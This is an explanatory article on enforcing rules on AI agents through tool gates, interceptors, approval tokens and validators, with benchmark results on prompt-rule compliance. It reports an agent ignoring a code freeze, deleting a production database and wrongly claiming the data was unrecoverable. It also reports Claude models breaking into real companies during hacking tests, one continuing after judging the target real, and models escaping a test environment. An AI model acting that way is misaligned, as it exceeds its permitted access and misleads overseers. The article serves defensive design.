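# Enforcing rules on AI agents with tool dependencies, framework interceptors and external validators

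## How agents act through tools, and what it means to make compliance the easy route

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is a function that a developer has made available to the model, such as a database query or a payment request. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers, and both jobs come with rules, such as which files an agent may change or which refunds it may pay. Developers usually put these rules in text that the model reads, either a system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, or an AGENTS.md file kept alongside the code. Models follow these prompt-level rules unreliably, and nothing else enforces them. The alternative is a gate, which is any programmatic check that an action must pass before it takes effect. When a gate blocks an action, the agent has to find another way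 to finish the task, and a good design makes the permitted way the easiest.

### One turn of the loop

The software around an agent's model, called the framework or harness, passes text to the model, receives its tool calls and runs them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the basic loop is common to agents in general.

A turn begins when the user sends a message. The framework assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far. The list gives each tool's name, a short description in English and the parameters it takes. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. To read a file, for example, Codex calls the `shell` tool with the command,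 the folder to run it in and an identifier. The framework runs the command, appends the output to the prompt under the same identifier, and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in a single turn. The turn ends when the model produces a final message instead of a tool call.

The model therefore only produces text. It cannot open a file or alter a database itself. Other software has to run the call, and ordinary code can intervene before the call takes effect. The results also come back as text, so if an action broke a rule but the returned text looks normal, the model has no indication that anything went wrong.

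Developers can place a rule at several points along this path. They can write it into the prompt, where the model may or may not apply it. They can put it in the framework, which receives each call before running it, or in the tool, which can check its own arguments. They can also leave the decision to a service outside the agent. Codex combines some of these. Its framework adds a message to the prompt that explains the file permissions and network access and lists the folders Codex may write to. That message is backed by a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a running command can do. The protection around an action depends on which tool the model picks, because the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user adds through MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents over a shared protocol) run outside it, and Bolin notes that they have to enforce their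 own guardrails.

### A cancellation that the policy forbids

An airline's customer-service agent might have three tools, which look up bookings, cancel them and issue refunds. A customer asks the agent to cancel a basic-economy ticket bought last week without insurance. The airline's written policy forbids cancelling this ticket.

What happens next depends a good deal on how somebody wrote the cancellation tool. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this situation in the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The benchmark's cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists and then sets its status to cancelled. They call such a tool policy-permissive: it carries out any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. A self-enforcing tool checks the policy itself and returns an error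 when a call breaks it. In simplified code the difference is two lines:

```
def cancel_permissive(booking_id):
    booking = find(booking_id)      # error if no such booking exists
    booking.status = "cancelled"
    return booking

def cancel_self_enforcing(booking_id):
    booking = find(booking_id)
    if not may_cancel(booking):     # fare, date, insurance, flights flown
        raise Error("The policy does not allow this cancellation.")
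    booking.status = "cancelled"
    return booking
```

The permissive version returns the same kind of text for a forbidden cancellation as for a proper one. The agent tells the customer that the job is done, and the transcript shows no sign of a problem, but the database is wrong. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent wrong state. It made up 78% of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now fairly old OpenAI model. That figure counts every wrong final record without a tool error, so some cases may be plain mistakes rather than breaches of policy.

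The retail part of the same benchmark has self-enforcing tools. Its cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason given is valid, and a forbidden cancellation raises an error and changes nothing. An extra gate in front of such a tool only repeats its check, so Reddy and colleagues advise developers to skip the gate or to build the policy into the tool. That advice is sound where the developers control the tool, but often they won't. The airline may have bought its booking system from a supplier, or its human staff may use the same function and have authority to make exceptions, so the check has to go outside the tool.

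The gates in their experiments are small functions that sit in front of the tools:

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

Such a function reads the records, writes nothing and calls no language model. If it rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives a structured refusal, which is a message giving the reason in place of the tool's result. The method suits state-decidable rules, which a program can check using only the call's arguments and the current records. For example, it can enforce a ban on cancelling uninsured basic-economy tickets a day after purchase, but not an instruction to be generous with customers in distress.

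Reading the records matters most when the customer is lying. In one benchmark task, the simulated user gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With gates, agents built on gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs; without them, they did so in at most 1 of 16. This is a single task, chosen because it shows the effect well, but the explanation is convincing. The model was wrong about the facts of the booking, so repeating the rule more firmly in the prompt would not have helped much.

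Gates come in three kinds. A tool dependency blocks a tool until another tool has run or a stated condition holds. For example, the refund tool might stay locked until the agent has looked up the booking. An interceptor is code in the framework that receives each proposed tool call before it runs and can allow, change or refuse it. An external validator is a check, run by a service or process separate from the agent, that determines whether an action or result is accepted.

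### The cheapest route that works

The design rule behind all of these is to assume that an agent optimises for finishing its task, and to arrange its tools so that the compliant route is the easiest one that works and the non-compliant route fails visibly. The easiest route is the one that takes the fewest calls and the least effort to reach an end state that looks like success. The assumption is a simplification, since a model does not literally calculate the effort each option takes, but it is a safer basis for design than hoping the model will recall every clause of the policy before every call.

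In the airline example, a permissive tool makes breaking the rule easier than following it. The agent can make a forbidden cancellation with one call and leave the customer satisfied. To comply, it has to look up the booking, compare it with the fare rules, refuse the request and probably deal with an argument. Once a gate checks the cancellation, the forbidden call uses up a step and achieves nothing.

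As well as blocking the bad route, the system has to offer a compliant one that is short. Here the agent should turn the customer down, so it needs a way to finish by doing that, perhaps by offering a permitted alternative or using a tool that hands the conversation to a member of staff. Otherwise, it may repeat the refused call or try a related action that nobody thought to check, such as paying the refund while leaving the booking in place. Reddy and colleagues guarantee that their gates block a particular forbidden action, but leave open whether the agent then completes the task.

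Visible failure helps both the model and its operator. The model can read the refusal and plan again, and the operator gets a log entry. Without that signal, even retrying is of little use. gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of its attempts at the airline tasks, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 8% of the tasks, so many tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. A deployed agent serves each customer once, and if failures are silent, the operator can't tell from the transcript whether that run succeeded.

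### Where the idea comes from

Computer security faced the strict version of this problem half a century ago, when the US Air Force commissioned a study of how people with different security clearances could safely share the same computers. The central concern of the resulting *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a malicious user who already has legitimate access to the machine and can run programs on it. A barrier around the system would not stop such a user, so the study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

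Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, or an attacker can change it. The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. The report then applied these requirements to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. GCOS III failed the second because most of its supervisor program ran with the memory checks suspended while working on a user's behalf. Treating the supervisor itself as the check would not meet the third, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

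A prompt-level rule falls well short of this standard. The model may fail to apply it to a given call, text from a customer can change how the model interprets it, and no one can test a large language model exhaustively. A twenty-line check on cancellations is easy to test, but whether it is also tamper-proof and always invoked depends on the rest of the system. If the agent can edit the framework's configuration or reach the booking database through another tool, the check does not qualify as a reference monitor.

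Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) published the best-known statement of the principles three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper opens with an airline example, in which a human reservation agent may make and cancel bookings but may not print the passenger list. Its principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder also advise being suspicious of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An AI agent that relies on a booking it looked up twenty minutes ago has a similar problem, because the passenger may have flown the first leg in the meantime.

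Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Agent designers do not always follow this principle. For example, the gates that Reddy and colleagues built are fail-open: if a gate crashes, the framework records the error and lets the call proceed. They chose this to avoid false blocks, which are refusals of actions that the policy allows. A fail-closed gate would refuse the call instead, which seems the better choice for an action as hard to reverse as a refund.

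Saltzer and Schroeder also described a precursor of the self-enforcing tool, which they call a protected subsystem. Only certain programs can access the subsystem's data directly, and everyone else must call those programs at fixed entry points. The owner can then impose any condition that a program can express, such as requiring two users to agree before a file changes.

These principles deal more with stopping forbidden actions than with making permitted ones attractive. Saltzer and Schroeder touched on the latter under "psychological acceptability", the requirement that protection be easy enough for people to apply correctly and routinely. Yee (2002), in *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems*, made this more specific with the path of least resistance, the principle that the most natural way to do a task should also be the secure way. Yee was writing about computer users, who mostly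 want to get their work done and attend to security along the way. The principle also fits agents fairly well, because a booking agent's task is to fulfil the customer's request, and the policy is a condition on how it does so.

Designers of physical products address the same problem with forcing functions, constraints that prevent an error by making the wrong action impossible. Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition* divides them into interlocks, which force steps into the proper order, lock-ins, which stop someone from ending an operation too early, and lockouts, which keep people away from a dangerous place or action. Wan and Bolton (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, give the example of a car that will not start until its fuel cap is in place. They separate hard forcing functions, which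 the system enforces, from soft ones such as warning signs, training and regulations. A prompt-level rule is a soft forcing function. The US National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS) similarly lists interlocks among its stronger measures, because they do not rely on anyone's memory or vigilance, and puts checklists a level lower.

Wan and Bolton also worked out when each hard type is necessary. Let $A$ be the set of actions in the correct procedure and $B$ the set in the erroneous one. If $B \subseteq A$, every wrong action is right at some other moment, so only an interlock can help. For example, an agent might look up a booking and refund it without first cancelling it. Both actions belong to the correct procedure, so banning refunds would disable that procedure along with the mistake, and the system has to enforce the order instead. If $B$ contains an action that $A$ lacks, such as cancelling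 a fare that the policy never allows anyone to cancel, a lockout on that action is enough.

Where several types would work, they recommend the least restrictive. Every hard constraint removes some of a person's or an agent's freedom to respond sensibly to situations the designers did not foresee. If a storm grounds a flight and the check doesn't cover that case, it will block a cancellation that the airline would have allowed.

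## How well agents follow rules written in prompts

Written rules strongly affect what agents do, but agents don't always follow even trivial ones. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. The rule was in CLAUDE.md, a file similar to AGENTS.md that Claude Code loads automatically. Without the rule, no model wrote the comment. With it, Claude Opus 4.7 marked 82.0% of its functions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 marked 54.9%. Opus 4.7 ran on a later version of Claude Code with extra reasoning switched on, so its higher rate may not be due to the model alone.

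The models had clearly received the rule, since they followed it on most functions, and it is too simple to misunderstand. Other experiments suggest several reasons why a model fails to follow a rule it has received.

### Many rules at once

Prompts tend to grow, because adding a line is the quickest response to a mistake. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well models follow rules as the number of rules grows. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as a word count, a fixed closing sentence or a ban on a particular word, and a program checked each essay. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

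| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this fall is plain arithmetic. If a model follows each rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, it follows all $N$ of them with probability

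$$P(\text{all } N) = p^N$$

Sonnet 5's result at ten rules corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.994. At 80 rules, the same $p$ would give a perfect essay 60% of the time. Sonnet 5 produced none in 160 attempts, so it must also have followed individual rules less often as the list grew, even though the added rules were mostly easy ones about single words. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but earlier work found the same pattern.

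Requiring a perfect score on 80 rules is a harsher test than most agents face, since only a few clauses of an airline's policy apply to any one booking. Models do better when each rule is scored separately. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which models write a business report that must include up to 500 given words. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when given all 500, and most errors were omissions when many words were required. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly. With a model like that, a prompt that passes every test may fail after someone adds a few more instructions.

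Rules also interfere with one another at much lower counts. In one test in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), older models wrote Python code to a style guide. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 went from 97% to 2%. Six rules are hardly too many to remember, so a better explanation may be that some are hard to follow together. For example, long descriptive names make it harder to keep lines short. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) introduces a score for such conflicts and reports that they were an important factor in the decline as instructions multiplied. An airline's prompt could easily contain such a conflict if it tells the agent to resolve every complaint in one conversation and also to hand disputed refunds to staff.

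A contradiction does not always reduce compliance, however. McMillan added a second file that told the agent never to put such comments inside functions, and compliance with the `// @tracked` rule stayed at 64%. Changing the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, or moving the rule from the top to the bottom, had no detectable effect either. The length result fits with Eliav's results if compliance depends on how many rules apply to the same piece of output, since most of McMillan's extra lines concerned other matters. Eliav also compared bullet points, plain text, prose and tables, and none of them was reliably best across models. Rearranging the prompt therefore seems unlikely to help much.

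### Long sessions and nearby examples

Models follow a rule less reliably as more text accumulates after it in a conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) measured this in simulated 50-turn conversations, using style and format rules taken from real chats. Averaged over 11 models, accuracy on a single rule fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start, and by 63% when the user introduced the three one after another. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, lost up to 12%, 25% and 40% in the same three settings. The other ten were open-weight models, mostly small or medium-sized, so the averages probably overstate the problem for the strongest agents.

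When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to roughly its initial level, then declined again, faster than before. So the models could still follow rules late in the conversation, but they did so best when the rule was recent. Repeating the rules seems to help for the same reason. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

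Coding agents show a similar decline within a single task. McMillan found that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session, although the pattern was uneven and differed between tasks. When building an analytics dashboard, for example, the agent marked 98% of the functions in component files at the start of the session and 14% near the end. McMillan had not set out to test for this trend, so it needs replication.

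The type of task mattered more than anything McMillan varied in the file. Sonnet 4.6 marked 71.3% of functions when it built the dashboard from scratch, but 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. One plausible reason is that the existing functions had no such comment, giving the model many examples that contradicted the rule. The study had only one editing task and did not test this explanation. If it is right, a customer-service agent would also be more likely to waive a fee that the policy says to charge when the booking's history shows staff waiving it.

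### When the task pulls against the rule

Rules about tools often make a task harder to finish. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that measures how models cope with this. It adds restrictions to 200 questions that a model can answer only by calling tools. Some restrictions cap the number of calls, some fix their order (for instance, the model must obtain authorisation before it reads certain data), and others govern the form of the answer. A task has seven types of restriction on average and a prompt of more than 4,700 tokens, the word fragments that models process. After every step, a program checks the model's output against the restrictions and returns an explanation of any violation.

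Ye and colleagues tested nine models. With extended reasoning on, GPT-5.2 did best, solving 18.17% of the tasks without any violations, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14.83%. A model also fails a task by getting the answer wrong, so the violation rate is a better measure of how well models follow rules written in prompts. Every model broke at least one restriction in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83%.

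Caps on the number of tool calls were among the restrictions that models broke most often. Ye and colleagues suspect that training causes this, because it rewards models for eventually reaching the answer by trial and error, and one more call usually brings the answer closer. They did not test this, but it fits the assumption that agents optimise for finishing the task.

Kutomanov cites a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which a demanding parallel task reduced compliance with rules on the form of the answer by 2% to 21%, but hardly affected compliance with prohibitions. This is mildly encouraging for policies made up mostly of bans, though a ban on a word is much easier to apply than one that depends on fare class and purchase date. *AGENTIF* (2025) took its instructions from real agent applications, where such conditions are common. The instructions average 1,700 tokens and 14 constraints each,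 and by Kutomanov's account the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

### Compliance in real projects

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied rules that developers write for themselves, rather than rules chosen for a benchmark. They collected files such as AGENTS.md from 268 software repositories, along with 6,541 changes agents made while those files were in force. They used a language model to write a small checking program for each rule, and ran it on the changes the rule applied to.

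They could check 2,053 rules this way. Average compliance was 59.8% overall, 66.0% for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Few individual rules were near the average, since agents always followed 54.4% of them and never followed 37.3%. Part of this split arises because half of the rules had three applicable changes or fewer, but even among rules with at least five, 86.2% were always or never followed.

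One of the researchers read a sample of 94 checking programs and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented the rule. Some were too strict, such as those that treated an example filename in the rule as compulsory, and many reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. The 59.8% figure is therefore rough and could be too high or too low. The split matters more to a developer, because a rule that the agent breaks every time will show up in a handful of test runs, whereas a violation that happens one time in ten can go unnoticed in testing and then occur in front of a customer.

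### Not knowing the rule and being wrong about the facts

Some violations happen because the agent never read the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents, running on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on projects with policies about AI-written contributions, such as a requirement to disclose the use of AI. Without extra help, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations occurred in runs where they had not opened it. Better prompting is the right fix here. A developer can copy the rule into a file that the framework always loads, or state it more clearly if the agent read it but misunderstood.

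Better wording doesn't help an agent that knows the rule but has the facts wrong, like the airline agent whose customer lied about the time. Models are fairly good at rejecting a false claim when the correct information is in their context. Eliav gave the same five models long descriptions of an invented universe, then asked questions that contained a mistake, such as whether a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave 412,000. No model agreed with the mistake more than 8.3% of the time in any test condition. With very long texts, though, the models often declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 89.6% of cases at the longest length it could handle. This suggests that the airline agent would usually catch the lie if it had the booking record in its context and the conversation was not too long. The developer can instruct it to look up the record first, but that instruction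 is another prompt-level rule that the agent may skip.

### Boundaries that existed only as text

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. According to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter code and deleted the live database. SFist (2025) adds that it also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

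No technical control enforced either instruction. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds a product's real data, and that this should never be possible. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a failure will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. It had also written that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. The OECD's AI-written summary is therefore probably wrong to call the loss permanent.

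Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which protects production data even if the agent fails to follow a freeze. NDTV quotes Masad as saying the change would "prevent this categorically". Fortune also lists better tools for undoing changes and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss the work with the agent without risking live code.

A year later, Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real companies during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find secret data hidden on a simulated network. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the prompt stated that the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, which Reuters' *Anthropic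 says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the exercises.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents. In the most serious one, the fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library for Python code, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real system.

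The sentence about internet access was a factual claim, and it was false. It made the mistake more likely, since a model that believes it is offline has good reason to treat any company it can reach as part of the exercise. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that in most cases the models held "a false belief about whether the environment was real". But in at least one run, Opus 4.7 kept attacking after concluding that the target was probably real, and a clear instruction to stay within the simulated network might have helped in that case.

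Blocking the connection would have prevented the break-ins whatever the models believed. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first evidence, and told the affected organisations four days later. It also planned to monitor its test environments more closely and tighten oversight of outside partners. A technical boundary can also fail, though less easily. SC Media notes that in a similar case that month, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the AI platform Hugging Face.

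### What prompt-level rules do well

Still, a developer should usually start by writing the rule in the prompt. This takes a minute and needs no new software, and the effect can be large, as in the jump from 0% to 67.7% that McMillan found with Sonnet 4.6. The main drawback is that each added line can make the agent less likely to follow the others, which is a reason to delete rules that no longer matter.

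Prompts can also include rules that no program can check. An airline may want its agent to be patient with a bereaved customer, or to recognise when a complaint is really a request for help. Of the 14,902 instructions that Voria and colleagues extracted, at most 44% were specific enough, and left enough trace in the files, for anyone to check compliance from the finished work. In the sample they verified by hand, the share was 27.7%. Gates can check somewhat more instructions, because they have access to the agent's actions as well as its results. For example, running a linter, a program that looks for errors in code, may leave no trace in the files, but the framework can detect whether the agent ran the command.

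Finally, an agent sees a prompt-level rule before it plans. If the airline agent knows that the policy forbids cancelling a basic-economy ticket, it can say so at once and offer an alternative. If it learns this only when a gate blocks the call, it may already have promised the customer a cancellation. Knowing the rule in advance helps much more when the agent's model recovers badly from being corrected. In CCTU, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its violations after the checking program explained them, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%.

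## Tool dependencies that fix the order of an agent's steps

A customer-service agent should check a booking before it pays a refund. A tool dependency enforces that order because the refund tool rejects every call until the check has produced the output the refund requires.

### Hard and soft dependencies

Agents call many tools in a customary order that isn't required. A shopping agent usually views an item before adding it to the basket, but it can add the item without viewing it first. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 50,011 tool interfaces to train agents and mapped the dependencies among them. They classed a dependency as hard if the later tool requires a value or state that the earlier one produces, and as soft if the order is optional and may vary with the task.

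An airline's refund tool might have both sorts of hard dependency, requiring a value (the booking number) and a state (the booking has been cancelled). Offering the customer a later flight before cancelling is a soft dependency, unless the policy requires the offer. *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which generates simulated services for training agents, uses almost the same categories and calls the habitual kind "storyline flow".

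Yue and colleagues counted 43,087 hard dependencies and 104,416 soft ones, though the counts are rough because language models assigned the labels. If about 70% of the links between tools are soft, a developer who logs the usual order of agents' steps and then enforces it will mostly be enforcing habits rather than requirements.

Some hard dependencies also need no gate, because the software already enforces them. For example, a refund call fails without a booking number. The step orders that need attention are those that a policy requires but the software does not enforce. A bank's database, for instance, will usually accept a new address even if no one has verified the customer's identity.

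### Four ways to build a dependency

The simplest way to fix the order of two steps is to give the later tool a required argument that only the earlier tool can supply. τ-Knowledge, a benchmark in which agents serve a simulated bank's customers, does something similar with the names of its tools. A tool may have a name like `close_bank_account_7392` (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026, *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*). The last four digits are random, so the agent has to find the name in the bank's documents before it can close an account.

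This fails if the agent can get the value somewhere else. A customer can read a booking number off a confirmation email, so requiring one for a refund doesn't prove that the agent looked anything up. The model can also make up a plausible value. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which each tool lists what the system must identify before the call. For example, an email tool runs only if its recipient matches a record the system has already found, so a name the model typed in is not enough.

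A developer can also make the later tool check the current state before it acts. In the thread *Best Practices for Enforcing Tool Call Order in LangGraph*, Eniola asked how to make an insurance sales agent show the customer the available plans, then the details of one plan, and only then enrol them in it. (LangGraph is a framework for building agents as graphs of steps.) The reply includes code for an enrolment tool that reads the conversation's stored state and refuses to enrol the customer unless the agent has listed the plans and fetched the details of the chosen plan. Fetching the bronze plan's details therefore does not allow enrolment in the gold plan. Each refusal names the tool to call next.

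Another way is to leave a later tool off the model's list until the tool's conditions hold. In *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), the conditions are small Python functions that query the agent's state, such as whether the user has logged in. Rewording a request cannot change their result. But a model can still call a tool that is not on its list, perhaps because the name appeared earlier in the conversation. In the paper's experiments, calls to unavailable tools occurred on 2.3% of turns, and a second check rejected them. Without that check, a framework that runs any function it recognises would have executed those calls.

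Hiding a tool also doesn't make the agent take the missing step. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern*, a documentation page for developers building agents on its platform, warns that if a filter hides the tools that need a verified customer, the agent can use only the remaining ones and never ask the customer to verify.

Salesforce therefore recommends using a workflow to set the order of critical steps. Before any prompt reaches the model, ordinary code at the top of the agent's instructions checks whether the customer is verified and sends unverified customers to a part of the agent that handles identity. Once the customer is verified, the process starts again and the model can choose between orders, common questions and a human representative. A full state machine extends this to the whole conversation. The agent is always in one phase, code controls when it moves to the next, and each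 phase has its own list of tools.

A required argument or a condition inside the tool applies to every call that reaches the tool, but a hidden tool or a state machine protects an action only while the framework correctly tracks how far the conversation has progressed.

### Preconditions and the graph they form

All four designs implement the same rule. Each tool $t$ has a set of preconditions $\text{Pre}(t)$. Each precondition $p$ is a test on the call's arguments $a$ and the state of the records $s$, and the call runs only if every test passes at that moment:

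$$\text{run}(t, a) \iff p(a, s_{\text{now}}) \text{ is true for every } p \in \text{Pre}(t)$$

The tools then form a directed graph, with an arrow from tool $u$ to tool $t$ wherever $u$ can make one of $t$'s preconditions true. In the airline example, arrows run to the refund from both the eligibility check and the cancellation.

Drawing the graph helps catch design mistakes. If two tools each require the other to run first, and nothing else can satisfy their conditions, neither can run. Sun and colleagues use a program to reject any generated graph that contains a loop. They also require each graph to begin at a single tool, normally the one that logs the user in, and to have a path from it to every other tool.

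Arrows alone cannot show whether a tool needs all of its preconditions or just one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, an early version of the benchmark now called SOPBench, combine conditions in four ways, with examples from a US motor vehicle office:

| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Single | Renewing a vehicle requires valid insurance. |
| And | A driving test requires the applicant to be at least 16 and to have passed the knowledge test. |
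| Or | Identification requires the account password or the social security number. |
| Chain | Renewing insurance requires a check that the user has a registered vehicle, then a check that it has insurance now. |

Developers can nest these, so in general a tool's preconditions amount to a logical formula rather than a plain list.

The word "now" in the rule is easy to drop in practice, because keeping a log of completed steps is simpler than testing live records. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a design based on completed steps, called Tool Sequence Guardrails. Its example is a transfer with four steps: verify the customer's identity, validate the account, approve the transaction and execute the transfer. Before each call reaches the company's other systems, a control layer compares it with the steps already done to check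 that the prerequisites are complete, that the call comes at the right point in the workflow and that the agent has not exceeded a limit on repeats. If the agent tries to transfer money before the approval step, the layer refuses and names the missing step. Teams can set these rules in a configuration file without rewriting the tools.

The article gives no measurements and describes a general pattern, not a particular system. It also does not define "completed". An approval step might complete by declining the transaction, or it might approve one amount and the agent then transfer another. A stronger dependency passes the content of the approval to the tool that acts on it.

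### A token for one refund

One way to do this is for the eligibility check to issue a token, a random string that stands for permission to make one specific refund. The server keeps a record of what each token permits, and the refund tool compares the call with that record:

```
def check_refund(booking_id, amount):
    booking = find(booking_id)
    if not may_refund(booking, amount):
        return refusal("The policy does not allow this refund.")
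    token = long_random_string()
    approvals[token] = (booking_id, amount, booking.version,
                        now() + 5 minutes)
    return token

def refund(booking_id, amount, token):
    in one database transaction:
        approval = approvals.get(token)
        if approval is None:
            return refusal("No valid approval. Call check_refund.")
        if now() > approval.expiry:
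            return refusal("The approval has expired. Check again.")
        if (booking_id, amount) != (approval.booking_id, approval.amount):
            return refusal("The approval is for a different refund.")
        if find(booking_id).version != approval.version:
            return refusal("The booking has changed. Check again.")
        delete approvals[token]
        record_refund(booking_id, amount)
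```

The version is a number that the database raises whenever anything in the booking changes. Suppose the policy allows a refund of $120. The shortcuts an agent might try all fail:

| What the agent does | What the refund tool finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the check | No token | Refusal that names `check_refund` |
| Invents a token | No approval under that string | The same refusal |
| Uses a token twice | The first refund deleted the approval | The same refusal |
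| Changes $120 to $1,200 | The stored amount is $120 | Refusal for a different refund |

The agent also can't run the check and then ignore the result. If the refund fails the check, the agent gets no token to give the refund tool. Following the rule takes one extra call, and none of the shortcuts produces a refund.

A real system should also tie each token to the customer's session, so that one conversation cannot use an approval from another. The airline should send the token with the payment as a reference, because the payment provider is outside the airline's database. A provider that recognises the reference can then ignore an accidental repeat.

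Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, proposes a general form of this design. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It has one author and no standing as a standard. A protected service computes a short fingerprint of the call's arguments and issues an approval for that fingerprint, tool and destination. The component that makes the call computes the fingerprint again from the live arguments. If the fingerprint, tool and destination all match, it uses up the approval and makes the call in a single step that nothing can interrupt. In one example, a support agent's approval for a refund of 12.00 must not authorise one of 1,200.00.

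Tokens are often unnecessary. If the refund tool can run `may_refund` itself, it should, and then there is no separate approval to protect. A token is worth adding when the check is slow, when it runs in another department's system or when a person has to approve the refund. Separating the check from the payment also lets the agent find out whether the refund is possible before it promises the customer anything.

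### Dependencies that prove too little

A common shortcut is to give the refund tool an argument called `user_confirmed` and require it to be true. But the model fills in that argument itself, so a value of true doesn't prove that the user confirmed. An agent trying to finish the task has an incentive to enter true either way, because the tool won't issue the refund otherwise.

The services that Sun and colleagues generate have a `confirm` argument on every tool that changes the database, so the agent can preview a call's effect before committing to it. The preview gives the agent a chance to notice its own mistake, but a confirmed call is no evidence that a customer has seen the preview. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) is stricter and allows a destructive call only in a turn that follows the user's confirmation. A framework can enforce this rule because it can distinguish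 the user's messages from others, but it still has to determine whether "yes, go ahead" referred to this refund or to something else. The airline could avoid the problem with a button in its app that shows the customer the amount and sends the approval directly to the server, which then issues the token.

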